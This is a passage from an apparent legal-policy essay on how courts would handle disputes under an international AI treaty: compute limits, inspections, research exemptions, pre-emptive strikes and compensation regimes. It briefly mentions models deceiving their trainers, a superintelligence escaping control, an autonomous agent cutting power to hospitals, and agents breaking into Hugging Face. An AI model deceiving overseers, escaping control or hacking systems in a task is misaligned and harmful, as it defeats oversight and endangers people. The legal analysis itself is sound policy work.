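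There are reasons to be cautious about letting unaffected states sue. Judge Xue Hanqin, who cast the one vote against The Gambia's standing, had argued in the Belgian case that a shared interest in a treaty does not by itself give every party the right to sue. The ICJ has accepted such claims mainly over genocide and torture, and no court has accepted one over a cap on computing. A late report about a small run would be a much weaker basis for an unaffected state's claim than a run above the limit. Governments may also fear that a rival's ally would sue just to get their developers' secrets. The treaty should say in one sentence that any party may sue over the training limits and the ban, but only affected parties may sue over lesser duties. State A must still have consented to the court's jurisdiction.

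### Judging a run before it causes harm

A sceptic might say that judges should not rule on a model that has not yet caused harm. AI researchers disagree about which systems are dangerous, so judges trained in law would be guessing.

The court does not need to guess when it applies the numerical limit, because states would already have decided how much training they were willing to risk. The judges would check only whether a training run exceeded the limit. The ICJ did something similar in its 2010 judgment on Argentina's claim against Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river. Argentina failed to prove that the working mill had caused harmful pollution, but the judges still held that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify Argentina through the river commission before authorising the mills. Such a victory may achieve little, since Argentina received only a declaration and the mill stayed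 open.

Approval rules make the claim even easier to prove. Under the MIRI draft, a state must report any run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing. State D can therefore prove a breach by showing that a run of that size began without approval, even if the model is harmless. Scholefield and colleagues would base their whole treaty on a threshold of this kind, above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and governance. A court could establish whether an audit took place even if it knew little about AI.

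Unless the court could issue urgent orders, it would nearly always be judging a run that had already finished. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, running at half of the 989 trillion operations a second that the MIRI draft uses for each chip, performs about 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It would pass 10²² operations in 34 minutes and 10²⁴ in about 56 hours. MIRI's five-day period for clarification would end after the run had finished, and The Gambia waited seven years for its judgment.

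By then, the two drafts would treat the model differently. Miotti's draft forbids possessing the model, so State A would be in breach for as long as the developer kept it. Article IV of MIRI's draft forbids the training run, which would already be over, so State D would have to argue that undoing the breach includes deleting the model.

The reply to the sceptic does not work for every rule. If State D claimed that a model trained below the limit was superintelligent, the judges would have to assess the danger after all, with rival experts and no agreed test. They should be reluctant to find a breach, except perhaps where the developer's own records showed that it was trying to build superintelligence.

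The limit itself may also be wrong. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make models trained at 10²⁴ FLOP more capable over time, and they concede that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. A court could therefore condemn a harmless model trained at 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and be unable to condemn a dangerous one trained at 9 × 10²³. Courts enforce speed limits despite the same flaw, but a dangerous AI system could threaten everybody, so states would need to keep the limit up to date. A government that thought it too high would have to persuade the technical body or the Council to lower it, because the judges could not do so themselves.

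## Claims about inspections, exemptions and measures against suspected violators

Most disputes under an AI treaty would be about routine matters, such as lists of chips, delayed shipments and inspectors kept waiting for entry. They would often arise when nobody had carried out a forbidden training run.

### Declarations, inspections, transfers and permits

Article V of the MIRI draft gives each party 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find every cluster of AI chips on its territory that has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s and bring it into a declared facility. The party must also file a register of these clusters with the treaty agency and update it at least every 90 days. These duties and those in other articles could lead to the following disputes.

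| Dispute | Likely claimant | Respondent | Legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or false declaration (Article V) | State D or the treaty agency | The state that filed the register | Is an honest mistake a breach? |
| Refused inspection (Article X) | The state that asked for it | State B, as host | Did State B deny access, or lawfully object to the inspectors? |
| Blocked chip transfer (Articles V and VI) | The buyer's government | The treaty agency | Did the agency have a reason that the treaty recognises? |
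| Refused training permit (Article IV) | State A or its developer | The treaty agency | Did the agency stay within its powers and follow a fair procedure? |
| Revised threshold (Article III) | A state or developer that must stop a run | The treaty agency | Would waiting have posed "a security risk"? |
| Punished whistleblower (Article X) | The state that gave the person asylum | The person's home state | Did the person report in good faith? |

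An inaccurate register is a breach even if nobody meant to deceive, because Article V requires accuracy and makes no exception for mistakes. Hiding chips "to evade this requirement" is a separate breach, and State D would have to prove that purpose. Omissions that look small can matter, because a thousand missing H100s, running at half their rated speed, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. Three such runs would fit between one register and the next.

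Once the Executive Council approves a challenge inspection, the host state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but these measures would not stop an engineer from deleting files. Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors, so State B could accept the inspection but reject every inspector. The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents this by letting a member object to names on the general list of inspectors only before it receives notice of an inspection.

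State B could also refuse a twenty-first challenge inspection in a year, because the draft allows only twenty. It could not claim a general exemption for military sites, because the draft has none and Article VII only lets the agency use less intrusive methods at sensitive sites.

Chip transfers need 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. Article VI presumes approval for sales between parties and refusal for sales to outsiders. Equipment for making chips would cause more disputes, because the Council must approve even sales between parties by consensus, based on its view of the risk that the buyer will divert the equipment or leave the agreement. If the American member blocked a sale to State C, State C might suspect that the aim was to protect American chipmakers. A court could check whether the Council had considered those two risks, without itself deciding how large they were.

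The draft leaves open whether the Director-General could make an emergency change to a threshold again if the Council does not approve it within thirty days. Allowing this would make the Council's approval pointless, so a court should probably read Article III as forbidding repeated changes of this kind.

### Help before accusation

A government that files its register late may be hiding chips, or it may have too few officials who know how to count them. A lawsuit makes sense only in the first case. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, a committee of ten states deals with failures to comply. The state in difficulty, another party or the secretariat can refer a case to it. The committee looks for an amicable solution and reports to the full meeting of the parties, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the state's rights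 under the treaty.

In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop producing the chemicals by the 1996 deadline. The other parties supported foreign funding to close its factories, but made the money conditional on regular reports and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russia objected to the export restrictions, yet it ended production in 2000. It might not have admitted the problem if doing so had led straight to a trial.

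The compliance committee of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had one branch to give advice and another to enforce the rules. In 2008 the enforcement branch barred Greece from emissions trading for about seven months because Greece's system for measuring emissions was inadequate. An AI treaty could similarly stop a state from buying chips until its register was reliable.

This approach takes time, and a state that was cheating could ask for help just to gain a few months. Article VII of the MIRI draft partly remedies this by requiring owners to switch off chips when the agency cannot verify what they are doing. State B could then get help with its register while the uncounted chips stood idle. Like the Montreal procedure, the treaty should also make clear that a case before the committee does not stop another state from suing. Otherwise a violator could argue that the court had to wait.

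### The research exemption and the whaling case

Exemptions cause harder disputes, because a state that relies on one admits what it did but argues that the ban did not apply. The closest precedent is the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers it "thinks fit". After the convention's members adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, Japan ran a research programme in the Southern Ocean that killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 it began a second programme, JARPA II, which aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Australia sued in 2010, arguing that JARPA II was not for purposes of scientific research.

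The judges asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and whether its design and implementation, including its use of lethal methods, were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They declined to define scientific research, to rate the importance of Japan's objectives or to decide whether its methods were the best available. But they held that the answer could not depend "simply on that State's perception".

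The judges accepted that JARPA II broadly involved research, so it passed the first test. It failed the second, and the court ordered Japan, by twelve votes to four, to revoke the permits. The court reasoned that a government may have several reasons for a programme but that the research objectives alone must justify its scale, so the officials' motives did not decide the case.

State A could not grant itself such an exemption under the MIRI draft. Article IV lets the treaty agency authorise exceptions for "safety evaluations", medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. These exceptions can cover runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but either Council member may veto them. If State A's developer started a run of that size without authorisation, State A could not defend it by citing the quality of the research.

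Suppose instead that the agency authorised six models, from 10²³ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so that researchers could find the size at which models start to deceive their trainers. Two years later, the developer has trained only the two largest and sells access to both. State D argues that the work was never safety research. The judges could examine the same features they examined in JARPA II.

| Feature | Japan's whaling programme | State A's models |
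|---|---|---|
| Less harmful methods | Japan produced no studies of whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing | State A has not explained why existing models would not do |
| Scale | The target for minke whales roughly doubled, with little scientific explanation | The plan gives no reason for choosing 2 × 10²⁴ rather than 5 × 10²³ |
| Plan and result | The catch of minke whales fell to 103 in 2012–13, and Japan took no humpbacks, but the targets stayed the same | The developer trained two of the six models and did not revise the plan |
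| End date | None | None |
| Output | Two peer-reviewed papers, neither on the stated objectives | One paper, on an unrelated subject |
| Cooperation | Little with related research projects | Outside safety researchers have had no access |

State A would probably lose, because its research question requires comparing models of different sizes, which two large models don't allow. Japan had a similar problem, because its own calculations showed that its samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to be useful.

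State A's best argument would be that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in large models, so researchers cannot study it in small ones. A court should take this argument seriously, but it justifies training a large model, not selling one. Japan had a stronger case for sales than State A would, because the whaling convention expressly allows governments to process and sell the meat, while the MIRI draft has no rule allowing a developer to sell an exempted model. Even so, the International Court of Justice held that Japan could not kill extra whales to fund its research.

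State D might also argue that "safety evaluations" means testing existing models, which takes little or no training. That reading is too narrow, because Article IV expressly allows exceptions for training runs above the limit.

The whaling test works less well before a project has started. In 2014 the judges could compare Japan's plan with eight years of results. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in less than five days, so anyone trying to stop it would have only the plan as evidence. Article IV requires the state to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP, but not a scientific justification. It should also require the research question, the reason for the model's size, an end date and a promise about what will happen to the model afterwards.

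Judge Hisashi Owada, one of the four dissenters, thought the convention left the decision mainly to the government that issued the permit, provided it acted in good faith. That would be a poor rule for AI, because State A might gain far more from a forbidden model than Japan gained from whale meat. But strict review can lead a state to limit the court's jurisdiction over it or leave the treaty. In 2015 Japan started a smaller programme, with a target of 333 minke whales a year, and excluded disputes over living marine resources from its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction. It left the convention in 2019.

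### How closely judges should review the treaty agency

Japan had issued permits for its own programme, so judges had good reason to examine them closely. A treaty agency that refuses a permit normally has less at stake than Japan did, and more technical knowledge than a court. If judges could replace the agency's decision with their own, every refused developer would ask them to do so.

Article 189 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea denies the Seabed Disputes Chamber jurisdiction over how the International Seabed Authority exercises its discretionary powers, and adds that "in no case" may the Chamber substitute its own discretion. The reason, according to a negotiating document published by the United Nations, is that substitution would shift the Authority's powers to the judges. The Chamber also cannot declare the Authority's rules invalid. It can decide whether the Authority exceeded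 its jurisdiction, misused its power, or broke the convention or a contract by applying a rule in a particular case. It can also award damages for such breaches.

Nauru Ocean Resources' case in 2026 was the first to test these limits, as EJIL: Talk! noted. The Authority argued that it had discretion to decide whom to question about possible breaches, and that the convention's drafters had not wanted judges to micromanage it. The company replied that it was challenging only the fairness of the procedure, not the choice to investigate. ITLOS agreed with the company at this early stage, holding that observing due process was "extraneous to the exercise by the Authority of its discretionary powers".

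Antsygina reports that, soon after the order, the Authority extended the company's contract by five years. The Authority also announced that the investigation "remains in effect", according to Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Responds to ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Provisional Measures Orders*. The Chamber could still take a different view of Article 189 when it decides the merits.

If an AI treaty copied Article 189, judges could not overturn the agency's refusal of State A's six-model plan just because they thought the models were safe. They could act if the agency had refused to hear State A, had demanded a permit for a run small enough not to need one, or had rejected the plan to help a rival developer. They could not strike down the 10²⁴ FLOP limit for everyone.

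That leaves a gap, because an agency could hold a fair hearing and still reject a plan over a misplaced decimal point. EU law handles this better. In a 2005 merger case, the EU's Court of Justice held that judges should leave complex economic assessments to the European Commission, but must check that the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete and that it supports the conclusion. An AI court could review technical evidence in the same way, correcting such errors but leaving the agency to decide how much risk is acceptable.

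Some decisions under the MIRI draft deserve less deference because governments make them rather than experts. For example, the American and Chinese inspectors who approve training runs need not give a reason for refusing. An inspector from either country could turn down the other country's run for commercial advantage.

Article IV of the MIRI draft should include a duty to give reasons. In 2008 the ICJ ruled against France because it had refused to send Djibouti a criminal case file without explaining why. A treaty between the two countries allowed refusals to protect essential interests, and the judges accepted that this gave France very wide discretion, but another article required France to explain its refusal.

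### Sanctions before a ruling

If the Council finds a violation, it may call for sanctions. Article XII lists trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans among the steps that should normally come before force. States are mostly free to refuse visas, but a trade ban might breach a trade agreement, and the target could then sue.

The state that imposed the ban could defend it as a countermeasure. Under international law, an injured state may suspend some of its own obligations towards a state that has broken the law, to make that state comply. The response must be proportionate and must not involve force. If the target turns out to have broken no rule, the state that imposed the ban is itself in breach.

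A 1978 arbitration suggests that a court would narrow this right. France had blocked Pan Am flights to Paris because the airline was switching passengers to smaller planes in London. The United States responded by moving to ban some Air France flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators upheld the American response, but reasoned that the right to retaliate shrinks once a tribunal can order interim protection. A fast AI court would therefore leave less room for unilateral sanctions than a slow one.

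### Protective Actions and the UN Charter

Article XII of the MIRI draft authorises Protective Actions, including sabotage and military strikes, against any state or other actor, whether or not it is a party to the agreement. The attacker needs "credible evidence" that the target is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement or is about to do so. The action must be necessary and proportionate and, except in an emergency, must come after other measures. As soon as security permits, the attacker must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or seek to change a government, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

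The conditions for an airstrike are looser than they appear. Article II presumes that unauthorised runs above the limits aim at superintelligence, so credible evidence of a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP could satisfy the first condition even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. The Executive Council's later review would not constrain a member with a veto.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, but the Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The MIRI draft relies on Article 51 and argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

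Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack. They often cite a standard that Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, set out in 1841 after British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. Under this standard, the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run fits the standard badly because it is not an attack, and the government hosting it may not intend to harm anyone.

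States cannot avoid the UN Charter by signing another treaty, because Article 103 gives the Charter priority. A party might consent in advance to strikes on its own territory, but lawyers disagree about whether that consent would still count if its government objected at the time. Cyprus shows the risk of consenting in advance. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey a right to act to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on that right when it invaded in 1974, and Turkish troops are still there.

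An AI treaty with an Article XII would regulate the use of force, unlike the Genocide Convention, on which Ukraine relied against Russia. A compromissory clause could therefore give the court jurisdiction over the strike, which would be an advantage for the state under attack.

### What an attacker would have to prove

In October 1987 and April 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, the US Navy attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. It was responding to a missile that had hit an American-flagged tanker near Kuwait and a mine that had damaged an American warship. Iran sued under a 1955 friendship treaty, which did not prevent either country from taking measures "necessary to protect its essential security interests".

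In the *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003, the ICJ interpreted that exception in light of the general law on the use of force. It found too little evidence that Iran had fired the missile, and it called the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The judges also noted that the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, which made it harder to believe that attacking them was necessary. They held that the exception did not justify the attacks, but Iran won no compensation because the attacks had not interrupted any treaty-protected trade between the two countries.

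Suppose State D bombed the data centre in State B based on one intelligence report. "Credible evidence" might be enough under Article XII, but judges who followed *Oil Platforms* would expect State D to prove what the data centre had been doing. They would also ask why State D had not first complained or requested an inspection, which State B would have had to allow within 24 hours of the Council's approval. State D would have a better answer if State B had already refused an inspection.

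Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for Protective Actions. On 12 June, the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was in breach of its safeguards obligations, which require it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

The board's resolution concerned Iran's years of poor cooperation over undeclared material. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and it did not authorise force, which the board has no power to do. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said a few days later that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make a weapon. Israel had prepared the attack for months, so the vote probably did not cause it, but an official finding made the attack easier to defend politically. Iran then suspended cooperation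 with the agency, whose inspectors left the country in early July.

If an AI agency's finding that a register was false might lead to an airstrike, its officials would hesitate to make that finding, and governments would be less likely to admit mistakes the way Russia did over ozone. The treaty should state that a finding of non-compliance does not in itself justify force.

### Early action and its dangers

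The main argument for early action is speed. A large cluster can complete a forbidden run in days, and if the result were a superintelligence that escaped control, no judgment could undo it. Scher and colleagues also argue that the threat of a strike would deter governments from starting such a run. Similar treaties often leave the conditions for using force unstated, but Scher and colleagues would state them because they think clear conditions strengthen deterrence and may prevent misuse. They also think attackers could probably shut down a data centre without much collateral damage.

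Honest mistakes would still be common. Suppose intelligence agencies watch 200 data centres, two of which are breaking the ban. If the agencies catch 90% of violators and wrongly accuse 5% of innocent sites, they will accuse an average of 1.8 guilty sites and 9.9 innocent ones, so only about 15% of the accusations will be correct. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist, after far more study than a five-day training run would allow.

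A powerful state could also use Article XII as an excuse to destroy a competitor's data centres, whereas a middle power could hardly bomb one in the United States or China. If either of those two countries struck the other, it could start a nuclear war, and the country attacked might retaliate despite having promised not to.

Whether a strike is justified depends largely on how dangerous the forbidden training run is. If the run had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, a government might accept several mistaken strikes to prevent it. If it were slightly over the limit and almost certainly harmless, the strike would be more dangerous than the run. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so letting one government decide alone whether to strike would be unwise.

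Disabling a suspected violator's chips remotely would be safer than bombing its data centres. Article VII of the MIRI draft mentions devices that would let the Council do this if it could not verify compliance. The commentary on withdrawal suggests that the United States and China could each install switches that permanently disable the other's clusters. A temporary shutdown would be better, because the owner could restart the chips if the accusation proved false. But switches would work only on chips fitted with them, and chips in a secret data centre probably would not have them.

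The treaty could allow force against secret sites only after the host had refused an inspection, and only with the Security Council's authority or in genuine self-defence. It could also require any state that relied on Article XII to attack a site to accept the AI court's jurisdiction over the attack. The United States and China would probably resist that condition, but without it the attacker could block the only review the draft provides.

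## Claims for compensation after AI causes harm

After the agent has cut the power to State D's hospitals, State D could claim compensation on two grounds. The first is state responsibility, which arises when a state breaks an international obligation. The second is liability, which is a duty to compensate for harm and may arise even if nobody broke a rule.

A breach of international law and harm that calls for compensation can each occur without the other. In November 1946 the Royal Navy swept mines from Albanian waters without Albania's permission. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that this had violated Albania's sovereignty, but it ordered no payment and treated the ruling itself as sufficient redress. A state would be in much the same position if it let a developer train a forbidden model and the developer deleted the model before anyone was harmed.

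If the treaty agency had instead licensed the model, every government had taken proper care, and the agent had still caused the blackout, State A would have broken no rule. It would owe State D nothing unless a treaty made it liable anyway. General international law probably would not make it liable. In 2006 the International Law Commission proposed that operators of hazardous activities should compensate foreign victims promptly and without proof of fault, but its principles are not binding. Governments that wanted such a duty have had to create it by treaty, one industry at a time.

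### Fault, strict and absolute liability

Under fault liability, a victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim must prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. Absolute liability is strict liability with very few defences.

The defences a treaty allows matter more than whether its liability is labelled strict or absolute. Suppose a hacker hijacked the agent and aimed it at the hospitals. The oil spill rules, which lawyers call strict, excuse a shipowner if a third party intentionally caused all of the damage. The nuclear rules, which are officially absolute, excuse an operator for damage from armed conflict but not from ordinary sabotage. The company responsible for the agent would therefore pay for the hacker's attack under the nuclear rules, but under the oil rules it would pay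 only if something else, such as its own weak security, had contributed.

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2020) argues that AI strains all of these rules because courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and some machine-learning systems behave in ways that nobody could foresee. Even strict liability often requires a foreseeable type of harm. Erdélyi and Erdélyi oppose extending strict liability to cover everything because they think this would discourage innovation. They instead propose guarantee schemes, at least partly funded by the AI industry, for victims whose lawsuits would be unlikely to succeed.

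In 2020, an AI company had a stronger argument that it could not have foreseen the harm its system caused. A company that releases an autonomous agent today may be unable to predict the agent's next action, but after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company could hardly call hacking an unforeseeable type of harm.

### The launching state and Cosmos 954

For an injured state, the simplest treaty is one that makes another state pay compensation. The United Nations' *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1971), which opened for signature in 1972, makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. If the object damages another state's satellite in orbit, the launching state is liable only if it was at fault. The rules differ because people on the ground, unlike states with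 satellites, have not accepted the risks of space.

On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some were radioactive enough to kill. Canadian teams searched for debris until October.

The search cost Canada nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, according to the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Schwartz and Berlin explain in *After the Fall* (1982) that Canada left out whatever it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway, and asked for no interest. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million in full and final settlement, without expressly admitting liability. The payment was just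 under half of the claim and about 21% of the total cost.

Canada had argued both liability, under the convention's absolute rule, and responsibility, alleging that the satellite's mere entry had violated its sovereignty. Schwartz and Berlin considered the second argument extremely weak and thought the Soviet Union could have replied that only the convention applied. An AI treaty should settle whether a claim for compensation rules out other claims, because State D would want compensation under the treaty without losing its right to sue State A for a breach.

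The convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property, and doesn't mention cleanup costs. Canada therefore argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use. State D could have more trouble with this definition if the agent switched off power stations without breaking them. It could claim for patients who died, but perhaps not for emergency generators, cancelled operations or the engineers who checked every computer on the grid.

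The procedure would otherwise suit State D, which would not have to go through State A's courts first, as Switzerland had to in *Interhandel*. If negotiations failed for a year, either side could demand a three-member claims commission. But the commission's award is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound, and Canada settled without using a commission. Nobody can know whether Canada would have received more from a court with binding power, but access to one would have strengthened its position in the negotiations.

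It is harder to decide which state "launched" an AI system. The space convention covers any state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility. If launching an AI system means training it, State B is a launching state because the data centre is there, and State A might be one too. If it means releasing the agent, State C is the obvious candidate. Governments accepted the space rule when they carried out nearly all launches themselves. Under an AI version, they would be liable for harm caused by private companies they do not run, even if the companies' conduct did not legally count as their own.

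### Nuclear operators and liability caps

The nuclear treaties make a company pay instead. Under the IAEA's *1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, "no person other than the operator shall be liable". Lawyers call this channelling. If a faulty valve causes an accident, the victims sue the plant's operator, not the valve's manufacturer. The operator can recover the money from the manufacturer only if a written contract allows it.

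In return, governments may cap the operator's liability. The minimum cap is normally 300 million special drawing rights, or about $420 million at the rate in REMPEC's *IOPC Funds*. Special drawing rights are the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. The operator must carry insurance, and its government must make up any shortfall below the cap. If there isn't enough money to pay every claim, claims for death and injury come first. Victims have thirty years to bring claims for death and injury, and ten years to bring other claims.

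Normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear the claims, and other member countries must enforce their judgments without reopening the merits. Governments can take disputes with each other about the convention to arbitration or the ICJ, unless one of them has opted out. An AI court could hear these disputes between governments and leave individual claims to national judges.

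Western European countries have a more generous version. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021), a nuclear plant's operator must cover at least €700 million. The country where the plant is located adds up to €500 million, and the member states together add up to €300 million, for a total of €1.5 billion. Governments agreed on these amounts in 2004, but the amounts took effect only in 2022, partly because insurers were reluctant to cover environmental restoration and injury claims made decades after an accident.

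Even €1.5 billion is far less than a major accident can cost. The owner of the Fukushima plant has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation since 2011, roughly forty times as much, with heavy support from the Japanese state. The treaties also help only if the relevant countries have joined. The Soviet Union had joined neither the Vienna convention nor its Western European counterpart when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid foreign victims nothing.

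*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats civilian nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI because both could cause damage beyond what ordinary compensation can handle. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes copying most of the nuclear model, with developers of frontier models bearing limited, strict and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Trout chooses developers because they can usually prevent an accident most cheaply, and because deployers have less influence as models become more autonomous.

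Under exclusive liability, the company most at fault may pay nothing. If the firm in State C had removed the model's safeguards, the hospitals could still sue only the developer. The treaty could keep a single defendant for the victims but let the developer recover money from the deployer afterwards. The oil spill treaties already preserve that right for shipowners.

A reactor also stays in one place, whereas the agent might run on servers in several countries at once. If nobody can tell where a nuclear incident happened, the Vienna convention gives jurisdiction to the courts of the operator's installation state. For AI, that exception could easily become the rule, and State D's hospitals would have to sue in State A or State B. The oil treaties are better for victims because they let them sue in the country where the pollution caused damage.

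### Oil spills and the international fund

The oil regime starts with the registered owner of the tanker. The IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) reproduces its treaties. The owner is strictly liable up to a cap that depends on the size of the ship: 4.51 million SDR for the first 5,000 units of tonnage, plus 631 SDR for each further unit, with a maximum of 89.77 million SDR. A tanker of 100,000 units therefore has a cap of

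4,510,000 + (95,000 × 631) = 64,455,000 SDR

or about $91 million. An owner who deliberately or recklessly caused the damage loses the protection of the cap. Victims can sue the insurer directly, which would be useful if an AI company had gone bankrupt.

An AI treaty could similarly set a higher cap for models trained with more computing, and remove the cap if the developer had knowingly exceeded the limit. Computing would be a rougher guide to possible damage than tonnage is to the amount of oil on board, because a small model can still cause great harm.

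If a shipowner's money runs out after an oil spill, an international fund pays. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year finance the fund, so the oil industry shares the cost with shipowners. The fund raises the total available for one spill to 203 million SDR, and an optional supplementary fund raises it to 750 million SDR. An AI fund could charge companies that buy large amounts of computing, including many that profit from AI without training models themselves.

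More than 120 states belong to the oil fund, and by 2025 it had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid about $1 billion, or roughly $6 million per incident. This record is the best evidence that an international fund can work, but it does not show that one could handle a $40 billion blackout. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the fund and the owner's insurer together could pay only about €172 million, while Spanish courts later put the damage at about €1.6 billion.

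### What an AI treaty would have to define

All three models depend on definitions that are fairly easy to apply to rockets, reactors and tankers.

| Term | Space | Nuclear | Oil | Question for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The launching state | The operator that the state designates | The registered owner, then the fund | The developer, the deployer or a state? |
| Incident | A space object causes damage | An event, or a series with one origin, causes nuclear damage or threatens it | Oil escapes from a ship, or threatens to | Does a misused or modified model count? |
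| Damage | Death, injury and property | Also economic loss, environmental repair and prevention | Contamination, environmental repair and prevention | Are lost data, lost power and shutdown costs included? |

A register listing the operator of each model would largely settle who pays. The operator would be the company that holds the training licence or, if nobody had applied for one, whoever controlled the training. The register could list a new operator when another company changed the model substantially. If anyone can download the model, however, victims might be able to find only the original developer.

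The definition of an incident would determine how many liability caps apply. Suppose a thousand copies of the same agent attack a thousand hospitals in ten countries. The nuclear and oil treaties treat a series of occurrences with the same origin as one incident. If the flaw in the model is the origin, all the hospitals share one capped sum. If each deployment counts separately, there could be a thousand caps. The difference could be worth billions of dollars, so the drafters should define the term themselves rather than leave it to the judges.

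Compensable damage should include death, injury, property damage, lost or corrupted data, and the reasonable cost of stopping an agent that has not yet done harm. The nuclear treaties added prevention costs after the Three Mile Island accident, where such costs made up much of the loss. Economic losses without physical damage, such as a day's trading lost in a blackout, could exhaust the fund, so the treaty might cover them only for hospitals and other essential services.

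*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares nuclear liability with vaccine compensation and the International Monetary Fund's role in financial crises. During the Covid pandemic, an international programme compensated people for vaccine injuries without making them prove fault, including in countries with weak courts. Tran thinks the same approach could suit opaque AI systems, but doubts that governments should finance it. Vaccines protect everybody, whereas AI companies mostly work for profit, so public funding could make taxpayers cover the losses from products that enrich shareholders.

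Tran also warns that high insurance requirements could exclude poorer countries, and that choosing a single responsible party might be nearly impossible in such a fragmented industry. The second warning seems too pessimistic for the largest models, because few companies can afford to train them and a treaty that limited training would have to identify those companies anyway. Tran's doubts apply better to small models, and to slow harms such as bias or cultural loss, which a compensation treaty should probably leave to other law.

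### An invented $40 billion claim

Suppose the agent causes $40 billion of damage in State D. All the figures in this example are invented. The developer's insurance pays $1 billion, a state adds $2 billion, and a fund financed by the AI industry pays $5 billion:

$40 billion − ($1 billion + $2 billion + $5 billion) = $32 billion unpaid

State D and its people receive 20 cents for every dollar they lost, but each claimant's share depends heavily on the order of payment. If $3 billion of the loss is for deaths and injuries, those claims are paid in full under the nuclear rule, which leaves $5 billion for the other $37 billion in losses, or about 14 cents per dollar. The oil convention divides the owner's money in proportion to the claims. If the same rule applied to the whole $8 billion, an injured patient and a company with a broken transformer would both receive 20 cents per dollar.

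How much of the $32 billion could be recovered depends partly on the cap. If the developer had another $25 billion in assets and no cap applied, State D would have only $7 billion in unpaid losses. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. A low cap would make victims subsidize a company of that size by bearing losses it could afford to pay.

State D might also sue State A for the unpaid part if State A had broken the treaty. The Vienna convention preserves states' rights under general international law, and an AI treaty could do the same while barring payment twice for the same loss. Large awards against states are possible. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission awarded about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants. But Iraq finished paying only in 2022, and most of the money came from its oil exports under orders from the Security Council.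 If State A had a veto in the Council, as the United States and China do, it could block such orders.

### National law in Europe and the United States

Victims already have some rights without a treaty. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Tran counts it among recent reforms that recognise how hard it is for victims to prove what went wrong inside an AI system. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and the victim shows that a defect was likely, the court can presume the defect until the company proves otherwise.

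If State D belonged to the EU, a patient injured in the blackout could claim under these rules. If the developer was outside the EU, the patient could sue the importer or the developer's EU representative. The hospital could not claim, because only individuals can. The rules cover death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not a company's lost income. They also require that the product was defective, not just that it caused harm. A developer could argue that the model was reasonably safe and that the deployer had given it access to the wrong systems.

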